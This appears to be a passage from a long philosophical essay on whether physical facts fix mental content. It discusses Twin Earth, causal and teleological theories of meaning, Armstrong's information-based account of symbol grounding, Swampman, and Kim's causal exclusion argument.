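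Neither theory explains by itself which outside connection matters. Block says that for his purposes the outer factor could be a causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with it. But *some* causal connection may not be enough. A tiger, the light it reflects and the image on the retina are all among the causes of the thought "There's a tiger", and a theory of reference has to explain why the thought is about the tiger. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that a generalised form of Newman's objection challenges every causal theory of perception.

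## Meaning as a relation to things outside the system

Many materialists agree with Searle that form never determines meaning, but think that other physical facts do. They reject claim 3, that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are syntactic. What causes a state of someone's brain, how the person came to have it, and what such states did for the person's ancestors are all physical facts, and none of them concerns the form of signs or the rules for handling them. If these facts determine what the state is about, syntax and semantics can be sharply separated without giving up materialism.

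### Reference and valence

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for a formal language. The truth of a long sentence, such as "A and B", depends on the truth of the shorter sentences in it. The truth of the shortest sentences depends on what their names denote and what their predicates apply to. Tarski replaced these remaining semantic notions with lists. For German, the list of names pairs "Deutschland" with Germany, "Frankreich" with France, and so on. He thought such definitions made semantics compatible with physicalism.

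Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, objected that listing what each word denotes does not explain denotation. The valence of a chemical element is a number that helps chemists predict how its atoms combine with others. A chemist in the 1890s could have defined valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained why the two elements differ in valence. Scientists later explained valence by the structure of atoms. If every such attempt had failed, Field thinks, they would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism. Similarly, he argues, materialists must either find the physical facts that connect "Deutschland" with Germany or stop saying that words denote things. If a list were enough, we could make witchcraft compatible with physicalism by listing witches and their victims.

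Field was hopeful, because Kripke and others had recently proposed that causes connect names with things. We got the name "Cicero" from earlier speakers, who got it from others, and so on back to people who had dealings with Cicero. Field doubted that causes could be the whole explanation, but he thought some such theory had to be possible if we were to keep both physicalism and talk of reference.

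McDowell (1978), in *Physicalism and primitive denotation*, replied that materialists need not give such an explanation. On his view, we test a theory of someone's language only through whole sentences, by seeing whether it makes sense of what the speaker says and does. The theory assigns denotations to single words only as a step toward interpreting sentences, so we shouldn't expect a separate physical relation between each word and its object.

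McDowell's reply suits a materialism that requires only supervenience. But Putnam showed that we can reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries, and adjust our interpretation of other words to match, without changing the conditions under which any sentence is true. If only whole sentences have to match the facts, it is hard to see what makes "cat" refer to cats. A materialist who believes that it does therefore has a reason to look for the physical account of reference that Field wanted, whether or not materialism requires one.

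### Twin Earth

In 1975, Putnam gave the best-known reason to look outside the head for meaning. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water".

Putnam imagines Oscar, who lives on Earth in 1750, and a double on Twin Earth whose brain works exactly as his does. (This ignores the water in human bodies.) Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry, and the two accept the same sentences and draw the same inferences. Yet Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ, the liquid that takes its place on Twin Earth. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid there "water", he would be making a mistake he could not detect.

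If Putnam is right, two speakers' words can differ in reference even when everything inside their heads matches, so syntactic facts about the speakers don't determine reference. This supports claim 4. It is compatible with materialism, because the planets differ physically. A materialist who accepts Putnam's conclusion must reject claim 3, even without a theory of how surroundings determine reference.

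Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that social surroundings also affect meaning. A patient tells a doctor that the arthritis in his ankles has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Suppose the patient's body and private history were the same, but doctors around him also used "arthritis" for some other painful conditions. What he said could then be true, and he would be talking about a different class of diseases.

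One could answer that in 1750 "water" stood for any liquid that looked and behaved like water, so Oscar and his double meant the same thing by it. The history of "jade" gives this answer some support. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people couldn't always tell them apart, and we now call both jade. The verdict on Twin Earth is therefore open to doubt. Surroundings still seem to matter sometimes, since two people with exactly similar brains can each think "That's my mother" and be thinking of different women.

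### A horse taken for a cow

The simplest theory of how surroundings matter is that a thought is about whatever causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe began the recent discussion in 1977 with the case of identical twins, Judy and Trudy. A photograph of Judy resembles both equally, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Similarly, twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree was twelve years old.

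On the crudest version of the theory, a brain state means *cow* if cows, and only cows, cause it. But on a dark night a horse may cause the same state. Since cows aren't its only cause, the state means something like *cow or horse on a dark night*, which is true of the horse. Every apparent mistake adds another item to the content, so on this theory nobody is ever mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

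The state could have other unwanted causes, such as LSD or the question "What kind of animal is sometimes named 'Bessie'?" Reflected light and the pattern on the retina are also unwanted causes, as they were for the thought about a tiger. Philosophers call the task of excluding these two the distality problem.

Stampe suggested that a state's meaning depends only on what causes it in normal conditions, such as good light and close range, where nobody mistakes a horse for a cow. But even then, retinal patterns cause the state just as much as cows do. It is also unclear why a state that means *cow* by day should keep that meaning at night, when both cows and horses produce it. We can't answer that a person who takes a horse for a cow at night is mistaken, because that assumes the state still means *cow*, which is what we are trying to explain.

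Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a term for a natural kind refers to the kind that is most *efficient* at causing it. Suppose someone's brain state occurs in four of six encounters with animals of one kind, in all three encounters with a second kind, and in one of four with a third. On Rupert's theory, the state refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often. Horses seen by day don't make people think of cows, so horses are inefficient causes of cow-thoughts, and those thoughts don't refer to them. But the theory goes wrong if a child always thinks of pigs on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" and often fails to recognise real ones, because the child's thought then seems to refer to the question.

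A more familiar way to recognise a mistake is by what the person expects next. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a forum dialogue about how researchers could tell what the inner states of an AI system represent. In a comment on it, one reader suggests judging whether people have identified a horse correctly "by their own lights" from their predictions, such as how the animal will look from another angle or what it will do if they offer it a carrot. This is a good test in practice, but it doesn't explain content, because the expectations have contents too, and something has to make them expectations about carrots.

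### Mistakes that depend on getting it right

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, starts from the idea that horses make us think "cow" only because cows do. If cows didn't make us think "cow", horses wouldn't either, but cows still would even if we never mistook a horse for one. On this theory, *asymmetric dependence*, a symbol means *cow* if it meets three conditions.

1. It is a law that cows cause the symbol.
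2. If anything else causes it, that connection depends on the connection with cows, and the connection with cows doesn't depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but that doesn't make salivation a thought about food.

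Asymmetric dependence explains mistakes without appealing to normal conditions or a history, and it seems to get something right, but it faces serious objections. A microelectrode in the right place could produce the symbol whether or not cows could, so hardly any symbol would meet the second condition. Indistinguishable things are also a problem. If nobody can tell H₂O from XYZ, neither could stop causing "water" without the other stopping too. Each connection then depends on the other, so "water" means neither, which is a poor result for a theory meant to explain cases like Oscar's.

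Critics also ask why the dependence should hold at all. Foxes, horses and electrodes can all affect neurons, and nothing in physics suggests that a horse's ability to trigger the symbol should depend on a cow's. The natural explanation is that the symbol means *cow* and we sometimes mistake horses for cows. But this explanation assumes the meaning that Fodor was using the dependence to explain. He could accept the dependence as a fact that needs no explanation, though materialists who share Field's view of valence will find this unsatisfying.

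### Indicators with a job

Fred Dretske explained meaning in terms of information. He held that a state indicates that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is exactly 1. Tree rings can't indicate a false age, so indication alone can't explain error. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends partly on air pressure, but it represents temperature because the thermometer's function is to measure temperature. A thermometer that performs this function badly can misrepresent the temperature.

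A thermometer gets its function from its designer. Dretske and others appeal to history instead, so that they don't explain thoughts by a designer's thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most of them hold that an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Secreting melatonin is still the function of a damaged pineal gland that can't do it, because ancestral glands secreted melatonin and this benefited their owners. Learning can give a brain state a function in a similar way, when rewards make the state more likely to recur.

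The appeal to selection is an answer to Kripke, who pointed out that a calculator malfunctions only in relation to what someone built it to do, and that a brain has no builder. If selection can take the builder's place, a brain can malfunction without anyone having intended anything. The theory then provides a standard of correct working, but not an obligation, since nobody ought to secrete melatonin in the sense that people ought to keep promises. Whether meaning requires more than a standard of correct working is part of the dispute over Kripke's "should".

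Dretske saw a difficulty with his own proposal. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In their part of the world, this takes them down to oxygen-free mud and away from oxygen, which would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, since they indicate oxygen-free conditions by indicating the magnetic field.

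Dretske replied that a creature represents something definite only if it can learn new ways to detect it. If there is no fixed list of signals by which it could recognise food, for example, its state can't have the function of indicating one of the signals on such a list. This requirement seems to exclude perception that depends on innate mechanisms, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition. Fodor raised a separate difficulty about learning. Suppose that a child learns to think "cow" by being shown cows in daylight. A horse seen at dusk during the lessons would have triggered the same thought. Unless we appeal to what the teacher meant, we could say that the child learned *cow or horse at dusk*. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

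### What the frog is snapping at

Millikan improved on this by asking what an animal does with a signal as well as what causes it. She argues that every representation has a producer and at least one consumer. When a beaver sees danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers only when danger was present. It can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, so a slap doesn't have to raise the probability of danger to 1.

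Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They look up when they hear the eagle call. Even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls, the call means *eagle*, because looking up helps a monkey only if there is an eagle. Most of the calls would then be false, but their function would still be to warn of eagles, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though very few do. The producer and consumer of a signal can also be parts of one brain, such as the visual system and the system that controls movement.

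A familiar example shows how much the choice of theory matters. When something small and dark moves past a frog, a signal occurs in the frog's brain and it snaps. This usually gets it a fly in a pond, but may get it a pellet in a laboratory.

For Millikan, the consumer of the frog's signal is the mechanism that makes the tongue shoot out. That mechanism exists because it fed ancestral frogs, and it fed them when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means *frog food*, and a frog that swallows an inedible pellet has made a mistake. This also solves the distality problem, because light and retinal patterns don't feed frogs.

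For Karen Neander, a signal's meaning depends on what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. Natural selection can favour a visual system only for responses it can make, and no frog's eye responds to how nutritious something is. The eye responds to size, darkness and movement. So the signal means *something small, dark and moving*, and the frog makes no mistake when a pellet sets off the signal. Errors are still possible, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs. The signal doesn't mean light, because the eye responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse.

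Others hold intermediate views. Nicholas Agar thinks the signal means *small, dark, moving frog food*, while Manolo Martínez thinks it refers to the natural kind that explains why these features occur together, roughly *fly*.

| Theory | What the frog's signal means | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | whatever sets it off | no, and nothing could be |
| Fodor | something small, dark and moving | no |
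| Dretske in 1986 | nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect the same thing | no definite answer |
| Millikan | frog food | yes |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | yes |
| Martínez | a fly | yes |

(Fodor's theory gives this result because flies make frogs snap only by being small, dark and moving. If flies turned white, other small dark things would still do it.)

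Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to argue that Millikan's answer is absurd. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would go towards it. It seems much more natural to say that they see red and like it, as Neander's theory implies. Millikan answers that what a state represents need not be what causes it. If it had to be, a tortoise could never see anything as food, because being nutritious is invisible.

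This disagreement has gone on for decades with little sign of ending, which critics take as evidence that functions don't fix content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these theories gives an example of the underlying problem. A new form of haemoglobin may spread among antelopes because it takes up more oxygen, which lets them climb higher, reach better pasture and so become healthier. Selection favoured it for all of these effects, and there is no biological basis for calling just one of them *the* function.

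But most of the theories in the table give the frog's signal one content. They differ on which step matters, and scientists can have reasons for preferring one. Neander argues that her answer fits theories of vision, in which animals detect surface features before anything deeper. Karl Bergman suggests that the frog's content is somewhat indeterminate, as vague words are, but that people's needn't be, because they have many interacting beliefs and desires. A materialist can accept that, since Claim 1 requires some determinate meaning, which needn't be the frog's.

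### Grounding as a measurable correlation

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that instead of asking whether an agent's symbols are grounded, or connected with the world, we ask what they are grounded as, and in what contexts. An earlier post in the same series, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, defines an internal variable X as a symbol for a feature x of the world, within a set of environments, if knowing X lets one predict x well in those environments.

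We can measure this as mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about the other. If x is true half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit when X always matches x and 0 when X matches it only half the time.

In Armstrong's best example, x is whether there is an intruder in a greenhouse. An alarm on the door detects burglars who use the door but not those who climb through a window, and a gust of wind can set it off. A heat-sensitive camera does better, but it fails if someone paints over the lens or a bear wanders in. A human guard is harder to fool, and a resourceful person with time, money and extra alarms is harder still. A superintelligent robot would be right in more environments than any of them. The ranking has exceptions, since a burglar disguised as a table might fool the guard but not the camera.

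A door alarm's state matches the state of its own electric circuit far better than the presence of intruders. Armstrong concludes that if the alarm means anything, it means something close to "the circuit is broken". Searle denies that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature, and Armstrong takes the real point to be that its internal states match the temperature only in a narrow range of conditions. This interpretation turns a vague question about genuine understanding into one that people can test. Armstrong also thinks this approach blurs the line between syntax and semantics. For example, if an agent always expects what it calls "snark" when it has "gavagai", and we suspect that "snark" is fur, then "gavagai" is probably a rabbit and not a cooked meal.

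As a theory of what fixes meaning, however, the proposal has the same problems as the causal theories. The camera's output matches the infrared light on its sensor better than it matches intruders, and the guard's brain states likewise match patterns on the retina better than they match intruders. If a symbol stood for whatever it matched best, no detector's signal would ever mean *intruder*. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined 8 basic theories that explain content purely by causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both.

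An alarm that rings only while the greenhouse is empty also carries just as much information about intruders as one that rings when somebody breaks in. To learn which kind someone has installed, we have to see whether the owner runs to the greenhouse on hearing it. Millikan's theory relies on this kind of fact when it appeals to a signal's consumers.

The choice of environments raises a further question. Suppose a neural network learns to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Its output predicts both colour and species, and Armstrong says that within the training environment it makes no sense to ask which of the two the output represents. A picture of a white cat would distinguish them, but calling the cat a dog is a mistake only if the network was supposed to sort by species, and the correlations don't determine whether it was. Armstrong could reply that the aim was to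 measure how well a symbol tracks something, whatever makes it a symbol. The proposal seems useful for that purpose, and it doesn't need to solve the older problem.

### A man without a past

Donald Davidson described a strange consequence of theories that appeal to history. In his thought experiment, lightning destroys his body beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing. Yet Davidson denied that Swampman has any thoughts, because it "never cognized anything in the first place" (quoted in Millikan 1996, *On Swampkinds*).

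Davidson's own theory based meaning on the history of a person's dealings with the world. Theories based on selection give the same result, since Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of him has a function. It isn't controversial that he can't remember Davidson's father, whom he never met. It is much harder to accept that when he swerves to avoid a lorry, he doesn't believe that a lorry is coming.

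Swampman may be a counterexample to theories that make meaning depend on a system's history, though their defenders have answered in several ways. He is not a counterexample to materialism, since he and Davidson differ in their physical past.

- Neander argued in 1991 that our reaction is a habit. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye ever arises by accident, so we attribute functions to anything that looks like one, and we go wrong in a case that never happens.
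- Millikan and Neander compare meaning with water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there could be no such thing, because water *is* H₂O. If having a thought consists in having a state with a certain history, then Swampman only seems to have thoughts.
- Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts. His theory is about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that someone who says this can't also claim to have explained what having a thought consists in.
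- Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini define functions with much less history, or none. For Nanay, roughly, a part has a function if performing it would help the animal survive and reproduce. Critics doubt that these definitions explain malfunction as well as the historical ones do.

The comparison with water is the strongest of these replies, but consciousness poses a difficulty for it. Many philosophers believe that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on the body at that moment. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red. It will then seem to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske accepts that Swampman would have no experiences. Neander and Papineau say instead that a creature could have experiences that aren't about anything. Either way, the theory is harder to accept than it first seemed, though a defender can add that if learning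 creates functions, Swampman might begin to have thoughts within a few days.

### Triangles and trilaterals

Theories that explain meaning by relations to outside things also have trouble with Haldane's example of triangles and trilaterals. Every triangle is a trilateral and every trilateral is a triangle, so neither causes nor correlations distinguish the two properties, and an animal that benefits from finding one benefits from finding the other. Yet someone can wonder whether all trilaterals are triangles without wondering whether all triangles are triangles. Quine's example of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts raises a similar difficulty, since the two always occur together.

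The mechanism may sometimes help settle what a system represents. Neander's theory counts only the features to which a system is sensitive, and a visual system could recognise the figures by their corners or by their edges. The two kinds of detector might respond differently to a partly hidden drawing.

A more general reply is that the thoughts have parts. "Trilateral" combines *three* with *side*, and "triangle" combines *three* with *angle*. Sides and angles don't always come in equal numbers, since the letter V has two sides and one angle. So causes can distinguish the parts, and the way a thinker combines them distinguishes the whole thoughts. This reply works only for people who have the concepts *side* and *angle*. It seems reasonable to say that someone who had learned to recognise triangles at a glance, and had never counted anything, might have a thought that was not definitely about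 one property rather than the other.

Defenders of the teleological theories also point out that these are usually theories of reference, and that "triangle" and "trilateral" are true of exactly the same things. People think of those things in different ways, and the difference can depend on the role of the thought inside the head. The example, which Feser used against causal theories, counts against the view that outside relations explain everything about content, but not against Block's combination of an outer factor with an inner one.

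### How far outside relations reach

Many thoughts are about things that no one has ever been in contact with. Addition and negation, for example, cause nothing. Most causal theorists therefore claim only that the right causal connection is *enough* for meaning, and they explain logic and mathematics by functional roles. They can again appeal to parts to explain thoughts about unicorns, since people have encountered horses and horns. Thoughts about tomorrow need some other explanation. So do thoughts about quarks, which are everywhere, so their presence never determined whether a creature ate or went hungry.

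Millikan's answer to such cases is that new things can have functions if the mechanism that made them has one. An octopus changes its skin to match the seabed, and even a pattern that no octopus has made before has the function of hiding the animal against that seabed. Similarly, a brain that evolved to learn about kinds of animal or individual faces can produce a state whose function is to pick out a face that didn't exist when the brain evolved. It is much less clear how this would give someone a concept of democracy. The account also doesn't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for anyone to write down, since sums that large have played no part in evolution or teaching.

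Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different worry. It might turn out that nothing is really coloured, and that our experiences of colour are all wrong in the same way. This is hard to describe on the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, because they hold that a state gets its content from something it tracks or once tracked. Mendelovici doesn't need to show that colours are unreal, and the objection seems fair on this point, because a theory of meaning shouldn't settle that question in advance.

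Tyler Burge objects that the biological theories find representation in too many places. Millikan's theory seems to imply that all living things have representations, even bacteria, and Burge thinks that talk of representation explains nothing about bacteria that chemistry doesn't. Schulte has replied by adding the condition that a sensory system represents objects only if it has *constancy mechanisms*, like those that let us see a person walking away as staying the same size while the image on the retina shrinks. Marc Artiga instead accepts that simple organisms have representations and argues that it is useful to say so.

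The most influential recent theory is Nicholas Shea's (2018). It applies to systems that bring about the same outcome from a range of starting points, where selection, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised that outcome. If such a system does this by using a relation between its inner parts and the world, those parts represent things in the world. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to changes in temperature doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to changes in light does, though only barely.

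For Shea, the relation can be either a correlation or a match of structure, like that between a map and a town. Newman showed that a match of structure is worthless if any match counts. Shea avoids this problem by counting only the matches that the system uses to achieve its outcomes. A rat's inner map would then represent the maze it helps the rat to run, and not some other collection with the same number of things in it. Critics have objected that Shea's conditions for representation are too weak, and his theory may also face the difficulty over the frog.

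Philosophers disagree about how well these theories have done. A blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, called it accepted wisdom that the project had failed and that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post itself is more optimistic. The pessimists are right that no theory most experts accept yet explains, without mentioning meaning, why an ordinary person's thought is about cows. They would have a stronger case against materialism if the theories had all failed for a reason that no physical fact could remedy. Instead, each left out something physical that the next could add, and the disagreement about the frog is over which of several physical facts matters most.

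## Whether meaning can cause anything if mechanisms respond only to form

Suppose one of these theories is right, and a brain state is about water because of its history or its connections with water. A materialist can then separate syntax sharply from semantics, since form alone doesn't determine meaning and other physical facts do. But the muscles that move someone's hand towards a glass respond to nerve signals, and nerves respond to chemicals and voltages. Nothing in this process responds to what the signals mean, so it seems the hand would have moved in the same way if they had meant something else, or nothing.

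### The formality condition

Fodor made this a principle in a 1980 paper, reprinted in John Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*. According to his *formality condition*, mental processes apply to representations only because of their form (roughly, their shapes), never because of their truth, reference or meaning. It follows that two thoughts can differ in content only if the representations involved differ in form.

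Fodor argues for the condition by considering what explains behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. He courted her because his thought had the form "I want to marry Jocasta". If it had had the form "I want to marry my mum", he would have behaved very differently, although both thoughts are about the same woman. Fodor finds it hard to see how two representations could differ in their effects without differing in form.

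Fodor accepts the consequences for machines. If someone types in a question about baseball pitchers, a computer may print "Robin Roberts, who won 28". The programmer can take this as a statement about Roberts, but that interpretation doesn't affect the computation. Fodor describes Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s as a computer that "dreams that it's a robot". It printed sentences about moving coloured blocks, but there were no blocks, only memory states like those that real blocks would have produced. Its beliefs, if it had any, were all false, and this made no difference to how it ran.

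### How form can keep step with meaning

If our thoughts cause one another only through their form, it is surprising that they so often follow logically from one another. Philosophers call a system that runs on the form of its tokens a *syntactic engine*, and one that runs on their meaning a *semantic engine*. Dennett thinks a semantic engine is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, so a brain can only approximate one. On the classic account, it could do so because a syntactic engine can be arranged so that its steps preserve truth. Haugeland's slogan was that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. As Crane describes the idea, causal relations among sentences in the head mirror the logical relations among their contents.

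We can see this in a simple adding circuit. High voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0, and the circuit adds two binary numbers, whose places are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It works on one column at a time, starting from the right. Each column takes in three voltages, one from each number and one carried from the column before, and puts out two, one for a digit of the answer and one for the new carry.

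| High voltages entering | Answer digit | Carry | Answer digit plus twice the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low (0) | low (0) | 0 |
| 1 | high (1) | low (0) | 1 |
| 2 | low (0) | high (1) | 2 |
| 3 | high (1) | high (1) | 3 |

When the circuit adds 6 (110) and 3 (011), the right-hand column has one high voltage, so the circuit outputs 1 and carries 0. The middle column has two, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column also has two, counting the carry, so it outputs 0 and carries 1 again. The answer is 1001, which is 9.

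The first and last columns of the table show why this always works. In each column of the sum, the answer digit plus twice the carry equals the number of 1s that enter, and a carry is worth twice as much because it moves one place to the left. So no step changes the total. This explanation uses numbers, but the circuit responds only to voltages.

Now suppose that low stands for 1 and high for 0. The voltages that meant 6 and 3 now mean 1 and 4, and the output means 6. Under this code the circuit always gives one more than the sum, yet every voltage is the same as before. So the classic account explains how form and meaning can agree, but not how meaning could make any difference to what the circuit does. Meaning did influence the engineer, who chose the gates to give correct sums under the first code. But that influence came through the engineer's thoughts, and our question is how thoughts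 can have any influence because of what they mean.

Some philosophers hoped computers would vindicate everyday talk of beliefs and desires by showing how such states could both have meaning and cause things. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) argues that computers don't provide this vindication, although he thinks computational psychology can do well without it.

### The soprano and the vending machine

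Dretske gives an example of something that has both a meaning and an effect, but doesn't have the effect because of its meaning. A soprano shatters a glass by singing a high note. Her words mean something, but the glass would still have broken if she had sung a recipe at the same pitch and volume. Dretske thought our beliefs could not be like this. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him as saying that a theory on which meaning is not causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset".

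Theories that explain meaning by relations to outside things seem especially likely to fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) entry describes Dretske's comparison with a vending machine. A coin is a quarter partly because a United States mint made it, but the machine responds only to properties such as size and weight, so a good enough counterfeit works just as well. Likewise, Oscar's thoughts are about H₂O and his double's are about XYZ, but their brains are alike, so their hands move alike. If we moved Oscar's brain into a vat and gave it the same inputs, it would send out the same motor signals. *It Is What You Think* attributes part of the worry to the idea that, since nothing acts at a distance, a thing's causal powers must depend only on what is in it and around it here and now.

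One response is that Oscar and his double share a *narrow content*, the part of a thought's content that doesn't depend on the surroundings, and that narrow content could be a cause. The Stanford entry compares this to saying that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value". The coins have the same size and weight, but it is odd to call that a kind of value, and it is similarly unclear that what the brains share is a kind of meaning.

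Another response is to describe the behaviour differently. Oscar's movement is an attempt to get water, and his double's is an attempt to get XYZ. Oscar's movement counts as an attempt to get water because a thought about water caused it. This connects content with behaviour, but almost by definition, and a sceptic will say that we have only redescribed the effect to match our description of the cause.

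### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed a more general argument that doesn't depend on where meaning comes from. Philosophers often present it as four claims that can't all be true. The names for the claims here mostly follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*.

1. **Mental causation.** What people believe and want sometimes causes their bodies to move.
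2. **Physical completeness.** Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. **Irreducibility.** Having a belief with a certain content is not identical with having any physical property.
4. **Exclusion.** An effect that has a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause, except in coincidences such as two assassins' bullets striking at the same moment.

Suppose Lilian reaches for a glass because she believes that it contains water. By the second claim, events in her nervous system are sufficient for the movement of her arm. By the third, her having that belief is distinct from those events. By the fourth, the belief could also cause the movement only by coincidence, and people act on their beliefs too often for that to be a coincidence. So her belief doesn't move her arm, which contradicts the first claim.

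The evidence for completeness is that physicists and physiologists have never needed a distinctively mental event to fill a gap in their explanations, and have little reason to expect that they will. Irreducibility seems plausible because people can share a belief even though their brains differ in many details. Exclusion seems plausible because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two independent sets of causes always produced the same movement.

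Kim gave up irreducibility for beliefs and desires, which he thought we could reduce to the physical states that play their roles. He didn't think this would work for the way experiences feel. Others object that the argument proves too much. Hearts and volcanoes also come in many physical varieties, so by the same reasoning only a heart's particles, and not the heart, cause blood to flow. Kim's supporters reply that even if nobody doubts such things are causes, we still need to know how they can be.

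The exclusion claim is the weakest of the four. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both he and his foot hurt her, but nobody thinks either makes the other redundant, because his foot is part of him. Exclusion is plausible for independent causes, like the two assassins, but a materialist denies that a belief is independent of the physical facts. This reply works best if the belief's powers are among the brain state's powers, as they might be if the belief's content is its role inside the head. If the content also depends on things outside the head, or in the past, it is harder to see how those things could help the belief move an arm.

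### Content as the reason for the wiring

Dretske tried to show that even content of this outward-looking kind makes a difference. He distinguished the *triggering cause* of an event, which makes it happen now, from its *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has that effect and not another. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, when a queen enters a room and a duke stands up, her entry triggers a state in his brain, which makes him stand. The structuring cause explains why that state is connected to standing up.

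Dretske argues that learning connects a brain state to behaviour because of what the state indicates. Suppose a rat has a brain state that occurs when a bar is in front of it, and pressing the bar brings food. The food strengthens the connection between the state and pressing. If the state had occurred at random, pressing in response to it would not have reliably brought food, and the connection would not have been strengthened. So the state now causes pressing because it indicated the bar. Dretske also takes behaviour to be the whole process of the state causing the paw to move, not just the movement, so explaining the connection explains the behaviour.

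Critics object that the rat's neurons responded only to other neurons during learning, just as they do now. This seems to be their weaker objection, since the neurons received those signals in that order only because the state correlated with the bar's presence. They also object that the correlation's influence is over by the time the rat acts. A will signed ten years ago can still explain why a niece owns a house today, but we usually think our beliefs matter *when* we act, not just when we acquired the habit. And much of what people do, such as booking a flight to a city for the first time, doesn't repeat anything they have learned to do.

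Dretske's own definitions create a more serious difficulty. A state represents the bar only once it has the *function* of indicating the bar, and it gets that function when learning gives it control of the paw. So the state had no meaning yet when learning connected it to the paw. The structuring cause was the earlier correlation between the state and the bar, from which the meaning came. On his account, then, meaning itself can influence only what is learned later.

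*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects the comparison between a duke and a thermostat that Dretske starts from. A thermostat switches on a furnace because the temperature drops, and the duke stands up because the queen comes in, but a Dutch speaker would give an *oorzaak* (cause) for the thermostat's behavior and a *reden* (reason) for the duke's. On this view, reasons can make an action understandable without causing it. But people often have several good reasons for an action and act on only one. In 1963 Donald Davidson asked what makes it true that someone acted on that one, and the obvious answer is that it made them act.

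### Programming for a cause

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit take a more modest position. They distinguish *efficacious* properties, which produce an effect, from properties that only ensure that something will produce it. Suppose the water in a sealed flask boils and the glass cracks. One molecule hits the glass and breaks the first bond. But the temperature also explains the crack, because it made it practically certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programmes* for the crack, much as a computer program ensures that suitable electrical events will happen without being one of them.

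Content could programme for behaviour in the same way. If Lilian believes that the glass contains water and wants to drink, some state of her neurons will move her arm, and it matters little which one. This also works for content that depends on a person's surroundings. Oscar's belief about water and his double's belief about XYZ each ensure that some brain state will make him reach, and it is no objection that both beliefs ensure the same movement.

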